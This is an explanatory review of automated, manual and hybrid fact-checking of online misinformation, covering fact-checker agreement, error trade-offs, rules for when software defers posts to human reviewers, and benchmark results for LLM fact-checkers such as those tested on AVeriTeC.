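# Automated, manual and hybrid ways of countering online misinformation

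## The steps of a fact-check and three ways to divide them

Online misinformation is false or misleading content that circulates on social media, websites and messaging services. Fact-checking, the main organised response to it, means investigating a claim and publishing a verdict with the evidence. There are few professional fact-checkers, and they work at large news agencies and small non-profit organisations. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) cites a census of 378 active fact-checking projects worldwide.

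That shortage is the main reason for giving some of the work to software. In automated checking, software reaches a verdict or applies a label without a person deciding on the individual item. In manual checking, a person reaches the verdict, often using search engines and forensic tools. A hybrid system gives some steps to software and others to people.

### What a fact-checker can check

Researchers do not fully agree on how to define misinformation. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 43% of the 150 academics defined it as "false and misleading information", and another 30% chose the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. The first definition suits fact-checking better because a checker can compare a post with the evidence but can seldom find out what its author believed. Most of the academics (77%) disagreed that satire counts as misinformation.

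A false claim is the simplest case to check. If someone says that an athlete won an Olympic gold medal, a checker can look at the list of medallists. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of language-processing tools, gives this example alongside two statements that nobody can check. "Reggae is the most soulful genre of music" is an opinion. What a stranger ate yesterday is a matter of fact, but no public evidence can settle it. Many posts mix fact and opinion, and *Request a Note* (2025) counts these as factual claims if they explicitly present something verifiable.

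Misleading context is harder, because every element of a post may be genuine. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. One mechanism it lists is "miscontextualisation", or placing authentic material in the wrong time, place or event.

### One post from start to finish

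Suppose a post shows a railway station under a metre of water, with a caption saying this happened in the reader's own city this morning. The photograph is real, but it is nine years old and from another country. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) analysed claims from 135,838 fact-checks published up to November 2023 and found that the most frequent image manipulation was of this type, a false statement about what a picture shows, often with the picture itself unaltered.

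**Noticing.** Someone has to find the post. Fact-checkers browse, follow pages with a bad record and read tips from users. One person Hrckova and colleagues interviewed went through lists of suspect pages every morning, some of them 800 pages long. On private messaging services, user tips are the only practical source.

**Deciding whether a claim is worth checking.** According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the American organisation PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, leaves a misleading impression, is significant and is likely to spread. The flood post meets all four criteria. Speed matters here too. Das and colleagues relay practitioners' reports that a check has little effect on the story after the first few hours.

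**Looking for an earlier check.** A striking old photograph has probably misled people before, under a different caption. Claim matching means recognising that a new post repeats a claim someone has already checked. Fact-checkers value earlier checks highly but have trouble finding them, especially in foreign languages.

**Gathering evidence.** A reverse image search may find the original photograph within minutes. For a video, the InVID tool extracts still frames that a checker can search for in the same way. The checker may also need to phone the railway operator, and wait for an answer, to find out whether the station flooded today. Hrckova and colleagues found that calls to officials slow the work considerably.

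**Reaching a verdict.** The photograph is authentic but the caption is false. Organisations label such a result differently. Snopes, another American fact-checker, has a "Miscaptioned" rating, while PolitiFact would have to place the post on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

**Writing the explanation.** The published article gives the photograph's real date and place and links to its sources, often to archived copies. At the organisations in the Hrckova study, fact-checkers consult at least one editor before publishing anything.

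**Applying a label or reducing reach.** The platform usually does this step. It can attach a warning to the post, show it to fewer people, or both. It also has to find copies of the post.

The table sets out who does what. The hybrid column describes one plausible arrangement among many.

| Step | Automated checking | Manual checking | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Software scans posts | People browse and read tips | Software scans, users report |
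| Worth checking? | Software scores the claim | An editor or team chooses | Software ranks, a person chooses |
| Earlier check | Software searches a database | A person searches | Software suggests matches, a person confirms |
| Evidence | Software searches and reads | A person searches, telephones, uses forensic tools | Software collects, a person vets and adds |
| Verdict | Software | A person, often with an editor | A person or a group of raters |
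| Explanation | Software writes it | A person writes it | Software drafts, a person edits |
| Label or reach | Software acts on its own verdict | Platform staff act on the person's verdict | Software acts on the person's verdict and looks for copies |

The three approaches differ most in the verdict row. A fact-checker who runs a reverse image search is still checking manually, however sophisticated the search engine, because a person still decides the verdict. The distinction is less clear in the last row. If a person rules on the flood post and software then labels 4,000 copies of it, the checking of those copies is automated, because nobody has looked at them.

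### Counting the mistakes

Software that looks for the flood photograph can make two kinds of error. It might produce a false positive by flagging acceptable content as misleading, such as a museum's post that shows the same picture with the correct date. It might also miss a cropped copy of the misleading post, which is a false negative. The invented counts below are for 1,000 posts, of which 100 are misleading.

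| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 40 (false positives) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misleading, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of misleading posts that the software flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other, since software that flags only the most obvious cases will wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more misleading ones. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are misleading (10% in the table), and falls when misleading posts are rarer.

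Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure. The software in the table classifies 940 of 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly. Recall is hard to measure on a live platform because nobody knows how many misleading posts went unnoticed, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample.

### Where the right answers come from

All these measures depend on knowing which posts are misleading, which researchers call the "ground truth". The term fits the flood photograph, but for many contested posts the ground truth is just a professional fact-checker's verdict. Some studies use verdicts that organisations have already published, but this does not work for new articles, which may never be checked. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* therefore used the most common answer from six fact-checkers,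 who were hired from national media organisations and paid $10 an article.

Fact-checkers' published verdicts agree rather well. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022, with identical ratings for 521 of them (69.6%). They reviewed the other 228 by hand and attributed 98 of the differences to different rating scales, 59 to a different focus, and 57 to claims that were similar but not the same. In another 13 cases, Snopes had been unable to settle a claim that PolitiFact did settle, which left one real contradiction.

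Fact-checkers agree less about degrees of falsehood. Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post* on Donald Trump's statements as president and found almost complete agreement that a statement was misleading, but only moderate agreement on how misleading it was. (The *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements, which left little room for disagreement on whether a statement was misleading.) *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the same two organisations over an earlier period. They agreed much more often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths than on middle ratings such as "Half True". According to *FACTors* (2025), they gave the same verdict on 49 of the 77 statements that both had checked.

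Agreement drops further when researchers choose the items and compare fact-checkers' individual ratings. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38. They agreed less on political articles than on the rest.

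More recent figures are similar. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand report that fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on 100 posts from X. A newer version of the study, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, covers 188 posts. In that version, fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3, a version of X's chatbot, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among expert evaluators was only 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. One claim they evaluated held that "most states" openly say something about the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how much support "most" requires.

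The way claims were selected probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of figures. Fact-checking organisations choose claims on which they can reach a verdict, and they read each other's work. In one of the 13 cases above, PolitiFact's article cited the earlier Snopes check. Hired fact-checkers have to rate whatever the researchers give them. A platform's queue looks more like what the hired fact-checkers faced, so the lower figures seem the better guide to it. They also limit how much agreement can be expected from software, since a program that matches an individual fact-checker 60% of the time on such posts may be doing about as well as a second fact-checker would.

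Published verdicts are also a weak answer key because few of them rate a claim as true. Lee and colleagues found "True" or "Mostly True" ratings in 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. Yet Wack and Warren found that when X users asked Grok about posts they doubted, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, counting only those it called either true or false. A test built only from published fact-checks may therefore contain too few accurate posts to measure false positives well.

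### How the main actors arose

Independent fact-checking organisations appeared in the United States in the early 2000s and spread to many other countries in the following decade. Facebook began working with them in December 2016 and limited the reach of viral posts they debunked, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2018). Twitter, now X, instead used volunteers, who write and rate short corrections in its Community Notes system. The system's public records begin in January 2021. By mid-2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, was also moving towards volunteer notes, and X users had adopted Grok as a fact-checker. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined this use of Grok during that conflict. Grok runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, search and write. Between February and September 2025 users sent Grok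 and a rival, Perplexity, about 1.56 million fact-checking requests in English. That September X also admitted AI note writers to Community Notes, and by January they were producing about 18% of the notes that raters approved as helpful, according to the news site Indicator.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions. For example, they can calculate software's precision from the base rate, its recall and the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags, without running a trial. They need other methods to check whether those inputs are right for a particular platform.

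In a test, researchers run a checker on claims for which they already have verdicts. Tests are easy to repeat, and a careful design can show where an error comes from. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten AI models the same evidence, so that differences between them could not come from the search. Accuracy still ranged from 72.0% to 85.0% on FEVER, a set of claims that researchers constructed from Wikipedia, and from 48.0% to 72.0% on AVeriTeC, which uses claims from real fact-checks. All ten models sometimes declined to rule on claims that the answer key marked as supported or refuted. Such tests do not measure what readers would do with the verdicts.

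To learn how fact-checks affect people's behaviour, researchers need experiments that randomly assign what people see, so that they can attribute differences in behaviour to it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), the LLM identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants who saw its answers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks did help. Testing only the model's accuracy would have missed this. However, people in a study may not behave as they do in their own feeds, and the model is now more than three years old.

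Field observation deals with real posts and real users. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) evaluated LLM-written notes on X itself because earlier work had tested LLM checking only in controlled settings. Causes are harder to establish through field observation. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok and found that actual activity fell short of the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. That result depends on the projection being right. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also noticed a fall in proposed notes, but say their data do not show that Grok caused it.

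Interviews and surveys show how fact-checkers work and why they ignore the available tools. Hrckova and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers in Central Europe and surveyed 24 across 20 countries. They found that some fact-checkers create fake profiles so that Facebook's recommendations will lead them to suspicious pages, and that none of the nine mentioned using the free tools for spotting checkable claims. Such accounts are weak evidence of accuracy, because the fact-checkers' verdicts aren't tested. These accounts also date from 2021 and 2022, before LLM checkers were widely used.

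## When software should decide and when it should pass an item to a person

Software that checks posts can label a post, leave it alone, or defer, which means passing it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the post is to mislead, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how good, busy and quick the human reviewers are. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

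### False alarms when misleading posts are rare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% (10,000) are misleading. Software with 90% recall flags 9,000 of these. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, or 49,500. Only 9,000 of its 58,500 flags are then correct, a precision of about 15%.

Precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of acceptable posts that the software wrongly flags. In the table, r stays at 90% and f at 5%, and only the base rate changes.

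| Share of posts that mislead | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

This software will have a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the posts are misleading, but it may have a precision of only 15% on a platform where misleading posts are much rarer. Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. To reach 90% precision when 1% of posts are misleading, the software would have to wrongly flag only 0.1% of acceptable posts instead of 5%.

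When misleading posts are rare, a model that misses many of them can be the better choice. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators of harmful content, which is a different task from spotting misinformation. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of the benign ones. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, it made the fewest errors of the models compared when harmful items made up 5% or less of the total.

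A platform can also raise the base rate, for example by having the software check only posts that users have questioned. If nearly half of such posts are misleading, as Grok's verdicts for X users suggested, the software in the example would have a precision of about 95%. But its error rates would probably be higher, since questioned posts are likely to include fewer easy cases. It would also miss misleading posts that nobody questioned.

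### Two thresholds instead of one

Let p be the probability that a particular post misleads. Suppose a wrong label costs 10, a miss costs 4 and a human review costs 1, and that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are then:

- 4p for leaving the post alone, because it does harm only if it is misleading
- 10(1 − p) for labelling it, because the label does harm only if the post is acceptable
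- 1 for sending it to a reviewer.

Leaving the post alone has the lowest expected loss when 4p is below 1, which means p is below 0.25. Labelling it has the lowest expected loss when 10(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.9. When p is between 0.25 and 0.9, the software should pass the post to a person. At p = 0.5, for instance, the expected loss is 2 for leaving the post alone, 5 for labelling it and 1 for a review.

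This is a version of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simpler form, in which either kind of mistake has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of c. The software labels an item if the probability that it is misinformation is above 1 − c, leaves it alone if the probability is below c, and passes it to a person if the probability is in between.

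The rule needs a separate score for each post. If the software in the first example produced only yes-or-no flags, the best estimate of p for every flagged post would be 0.15. That is below 0.25, so the lowest-cost policy would be to ignore the flags. Leaving all 10,000 misleading posts alone costs 40,000, while reviewing every flag costs 62,500 (including 4,000 for the posts the software missed) and labelling every flag costs 499,000. If a miss costs 10 instead of 4, perhaps because the posts are spreading fast, reviewing every flag becomes worthwhile because it costs 68,500, compared with 100,000 for ignoring them.

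### Fallible and scarce reviewers

Real reviewers sometimes clear a misleading post or label an acceptable one. If they are wrong with probability e on any post, a review costs 1 + e(4p + 10(1 − p)). With e at 10%, deferral is cheapest only when p is between 0.43 and 0.85.

A shortage of reviewers narrows the band further. If 50,000 posts fall inside it and reviewers can look at only 10,000, they should take the posts where a review saves the most. This is equivalent to raising the minimum saving that justifies a review until only 10,000 posts qualify. The table uses an assumed minimum of 2.

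| Reviewers | Leave alone below | Label above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, cost 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, cost 1 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Always right, effective cost 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, effective cost 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| None available | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A platform that followed the fourth row would label some posts that had a one-in-four chance of being acceptable. This policy still has the lowest cost on these figures, but the people who wrote those posts may object to it.

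At a cost of 1 per review, the band in which software should pass an item to a person disappears once reviewers are wrong about a third of the time. An error rate near that is plausible for contested posts. The fact-checkers in the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand agreed about 60% of the time. If two people answer yes or no, err independently and agree that often, each is right only about 72% of the time. This is a rough comparison, because some of the fact-checkers' disagreements may have come from unclear posts rather than mistakes.

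### Sending people the posts they are better at

The table uses a single error rate for reviewers, but they will judge some posts better than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", which uses the person's expected loss on each item, whereas Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral. They prove that the two are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same for every item. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

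Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where all errors are equally serious and deferring to a person carries no penalty. The software should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software's best guess.

In the flood photograph example, suppose the software has an 80% chance of judging the caption correctly, and a reviewer who can telephone the railway operator has a 97% chance. On another post, in a language no reviewer reads well, the software has a 60% chance and a reviewer 55%. A rule based only on the software's uncertainty would defer the foreign-language post and lose 5 percentage points of accuracy on it. Learning to defer would instead send the reviewer the flood photograph and gain 17 points.

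To learn such a rule, the software needs past items with both the right answer and the reviewer's answer. Mozannar and Sontag train a single model that can either classify an item or defer it, so it can concentrate on the items people handle badly. In an image test with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training examples, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately. The advantage was much smaller on 24,783 tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. With a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, the combined system was right 92.9% of the time and the other method 92.4%.

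A platform can't infer the fairness of a hybrid system from tests of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the software alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the separate-confidence method combined the two, the gap rose to 0.45.

Consulting a reviewer who knows more than the software is useful only if the answer could change what the platform does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the software's choice after hearing the person's view. Suppose the software estimates p at 0.05 and a reviewer's quick impression would raise it to 0.40 at most. The reviewer adds a lot of information, but with the costs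 above and no further review available, the platform would still leave the post alone.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with a chest X-ray model, five radiologists and 500 images, varying only how much each kind of error counted. When both kinds counted equally, the readings that improved the model's predictions most also tended to improve decisions most. When a false positive counted five times as much as a false negative, the radiologist's reading had no value for the decision in 97% of the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most. Platforms that are especially worried about wrong labels may be in a similar position. If so, they would waste reviews by sending out the items on which reviewers are most likely to disagree with the software.

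### Queues

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds to decide which posts reviewers see, and Lykouris and Weng find two faults with this. Fixed thresholds ignore how uncertain each prediction is, though posts with the same average predicted harm can differ in uncertainty, and a review is more useful where uncertainty is greater. Fixed thresholds also ignore the queue, so reviewers get too many posts when they are overloaded and too few when they are idle.

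Their alternative sends a post to human review only if the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the loss from making other posts wait. It estimates the loss from waiting by counting similar posts already in the queue. In their worst cases, the avoidable loss from using only software or only people grows in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. Under their rule, it grows roughly with the square root of that time.

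In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out how the threshold for deferring should change when an LLM answers questions and experts take the doubtful ones. The LLM should defer if the expected cost of its error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose an error costs 10 and a review costs 1. If an expert is idle, the LLM should defer any question it is less than 90% likely to get right. If the backlog adds 3 in waiting costs, that threshold falls to 60%. The researchers tested this on mathematics and medical questions, and they assume that experts never make mistakes.

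Most deferral methods learn their rule in advance from a fixed dataset, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A fixed rule is poorly suited to misinformation because the topics change, and the software's accuracy changes with them.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest practical test. The team, mostly at Zefr, trained a small second model to predict when an LLM's moderation decision was wrong. Its inputs include the LLM's probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it reports missing evidence or an unclear policy. On a set of harmful texts, compared with the best simple confidence rule, the second model reduced the number of items that GPT-4o mini passed to people from 331 to 148 and the reported cost from $132 to $38. The gains on a set of videos were mixed.

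The $38 figure cannot be the total bill, because the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Trusting every software decision cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error, and the study puts the cost of a review at about 64% of that. The cost formula doesn't charge for an error that a reviewer catches, and it also gives a credit for it. Even with that credit, the simple confidence rule did worse than having no reviewers. At this price, a review pays for itself only if the software is at least 64% likely to be wrong.

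### The cost of waiting

Suppose the rate of new views of a post halves every 5 hours. After t hours, the share of views still to come is 2^(−t/5), which is about 44% at 6 hours. Fact-checkers who take 6 hours and catch 95% of misleading posts can prevent at most 41% of the exposure. Software that takes 15 minutes and catches 60% can prevent 58%. To match it, the fact-checkers would have to finish within about three and a half hours.

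A platform could also use both software and fact-checkers. If the software labels posts first and the fact-checkers later label the ones it missed, they can prevent 73% of the exposure. But an acceptable post that the software wrongly labels would keep the label for more than half of its views before anyone removed it.

Delay also changes the deferral thresholds. If a post stays up without a label while it waits 6 hours for review, the review can prevent only 44% of the harm from a miss. Even with perfect reviewers at a cost of 1, deferral is the best option only between 0.57 and 0.73, compared with 0.25 and 0.90 when reviews are instant. An early model of when to send stories to fact-checkers, *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (2017), assumes that checking takes no time, which makes human checking look better than it is.

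The 5-hour figure matters a great deal, and platforms differ. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that the median tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes. If views kept halving at that rate, a check after 6 hours would reach about 4% of them and could save at most 0.18 of the 4 that a miss costs, which is less than the cost of the review. In the data behind *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), however, the median item took about 3 days to collect 95% of its views. On a smooth curve, 78% of the views would still be to come after 6 hours, although the real curves rose and fell with the time of day. Averages may also mislead, because the posts most worth checking are often those that keep spreading.

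### Overconfidence and shared mistakes

The thresholds work properly only if the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are misleading. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Inexact probabilities still lead to the right decision if each post falls on the correct side of each threshold, but overconfidence can push posts across. If only 80% of the posts scored at 0.95 are misleading, the expected loss from labelling one of them is 2, twice that of a review.

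All six general-purpose models in Hu's tests were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, so platforms can correct much of this overconfidence with a modest set of labelled examples. But rescaling doesn't change how items rank by certainty, and that ranking determines which ones people review. Hu simulated sending the least certain half of the items to reviewers. The error rate on the rest was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% on all items, but still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. These models are small and old by current standards.

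*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that combining a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning gives better-calibrated confidence than asking the model how sure it is. Even with good calibration, passing claims to people may not be worthwhile. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) let an LLM agent answer "uncertain". It did so on 6 of 95 claims and got 2 of the other 89 wrong. The same LLM with ordinary web search answered all 95 and also got 2 wrong, so the six deferrals would have created work for people without reducing the number of errors. The claims were easy for current models, so deferral had little room to help.

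A second model may miss many of the first model's errors, because models often make the same mistakes. If two models each err on 10% of posts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. But in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items in three language tests, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have been hard or badly labelled. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large benchmark, and more often if both models were accurate. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies shared some high-confidence errors.

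Deferral rules based on uncertainty will not catch errors that the software makes confidently. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) therefore recommends that people fully review a random share of cases, including those on which the software seems sure. It also recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the software's reasons, to limit automation bias.

### Who sets the costs

The costs of 10, 4 and 1 reflect a judgement that wrongly labelling a post is worse than missing a misleading one. If a miss costs 10 and a wrong label 4, perhaps for false medical advice during an epidemic, the thresholds become 0.10 and 0.75. Data on accuracy cannot show which set of costs is right. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the customers a business would expect to lose, which is reasonable for a company but captures little of the harm to the public. They also acknowledge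 that fixed costs are unrealistic, because errors differ in severity.

A platform can limit the share of its software's errors that escape review instead of putting a number on the harm each error does. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that keeps this share below a chosen level while sending people as few decisions as possible. The guarantee holds however poor the software's confidence scores are, although poor scores mean more reviews. The method assumes that the human auditor is always right, and someone still has to choose the level.

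### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose reviewers check all 58,500 flags in the first example and find 9,000 misleading posts. The platform can then calculate the software's precision, which is about 15%, but not its recall, because the review records would be the same whether the software had missed 1,000 misleading posts or 11,000.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. A diagnostic test's accuracy is hard to judge if only selected patients get the definitive examination. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers may drop an investigation that is inconclusive or finds no misinformation, so their archives have the same weakness.

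The problem can get worse over time. Saketos and colleagues describe a system that stops passing items at a given confidence level to people after the software happens to get a few right at that level. It then receives no more labels that could correct the mistake. They propose using a deliberately low estimate of the software's accuracy until people have reviewed enough items. Lykouris and Weng instead prioritize a few posts whose labels would help improve the software, with no more than one of these posts waiting at a time.

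*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail when human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include everything that influenced those decisions. If reviewers never see a certain kind of post, giving extra weight to the posts they do see will not show how often that kind misleads.

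A platform can estimate its recall by reviewing a random sample of unflagged posts, but this takes many reviews when misleading posts are rare. In the example, 1,000 of the 941,500 unflagged posts are misleading, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 11 of them. The platform could then conclude only that its recall was probably between 83% and 95%.

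## Tests of automated checkers against professional verdicts

To set sensible thresholds, a platform needs to know how often its automated checker is right. In tests against professional fact-checkers' verdicts, published scores range from about a third to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the claims, the available evidence and the scoring rules.

### How the software reaches a verdict

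Suppose the caption on the flood photograph reads "Our central station is under a metre of water this morning". A typical automated checker would take these steps:

1. It finds the checkable statement and adds whatever a reader would need to understand it alone, such as the name of the city and the date.
2. It writes search queries. It can search for the statement itself or for answers to questions, such as "Was the station open today?"
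3. It retrieves pages and keeps the most relevant passages. Keyword search looks for shared words and "dense" search for similar meaning, so many systems combine them.
4. An LLM judges whether the passages support or refute the claim, either one at a time or all together.
5. The software gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". It abstains by answering "not enough evidence".

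AI note writers on X do similar research, but human raters decide whether other users see the result.

Checking a claim can take more than one search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. The software has to find out who founded Acme, which town that person was born in and which country the town is in. A single query could easily miss the page about the town, which doesn't mention Acme. An LLM agent can use each answer to write the next query, but in the study's tests, such procedures made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and were not consistently more accurate.

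### Benchmarks and their scoring

Early projects covered only parts of fact-checking. ClaimBuster (2017) scored sentences by how much they deserved a check, without judging whether they were true. LIAR (2017) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with reference answers. It paired real statements with PolitiFact's ratings but included no evidence. FEVER (2018) included evidence, but only from Wikipedia, and its claims did not come from real life.

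AVeriTeC, released in 2023, pairs claims that fact-checkers had investigated with web evidence written as questions and answers. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a politician's claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose by about 3.4% in 2018, so the reference verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

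The software scores on a claim only if it gives the right verdict and finds adequate evidence, which limits the credit for lucky guesses. In the 2025 contest, an LLM split the reference evidence into single facts and counted how many the software's evidence supported. The final score was the share of claims on which the verdict was right and the evidence supported more than half of those facts.

The table gives the winning scores from three contests. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which had 21 entries. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent, which used claims that combine text and images.

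| Contest | Winner's model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | A closed commercial LLM | 63% | Older measure of evidence |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | Qwen3-14B | 33% | New measure; open models only, on one graphics processor, within a minute per claim |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | Lower evidence threshold (0.3 instead of 0.5); any model |

The organisers changed the evidence measure, restricted the hardware and used newer claims, so the fall from 63% to 33% does not show that the software got worse. The old measure compared wording and had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the 2025 winners, lists scores under both measures. The organisers' simple baseline would have come first under the old measure, with 50% to the winner's 41%, but it scored 20% to the winner's 33% under the new one.

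The winner scored 33% but may have got more than a third of its verdicts right, because a correct verdict scores nothing if its evidence differs too much from the reference evidence. Human raters in 2025 judged about 80% of the entrants' evidence mostly or very relevant, but said that 41% of it covered little or none of the reference evidence. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a country's rank in alcohol consumption and the litres it consumes per person can support the same conclusion, even if the two pieces of evidence share few words. The new measure handles such cases better, although its correlation with the human ratings of coverage is only about 0.4.

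The software was particularly bad at identifying claims that should not get a firm verdict. No system in the 2025 contest scored above 10% on claims whose reference verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". When human raters thought a system's evidence was insufficient, the system's verdict matched theirs only 24% of the time. It was "refuted" in 41% of these cases and "supported" in 30%. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a platform should not rely on such systems' abstentions to decide which posts people review.

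### LLMs with web search

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 LLMs on PolitiFact's six-point scale. They compared all the models on 6,137 claims. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and models with extended reasoning, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.0 models with search did worse than those without it and almost never cited a page. The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90, and even the weakest model improved considerably.

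DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information. But their database makes the task much easier than a new investigation. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the first six results 98% of the time. The 0.90 therefore shows that an LLM can recognise a claim someone has already checked and repeat the verdict. That is valuable for old claims that keep returning, like the one about the flood photograph, but it gives little idea of how the model would handle a new claim.

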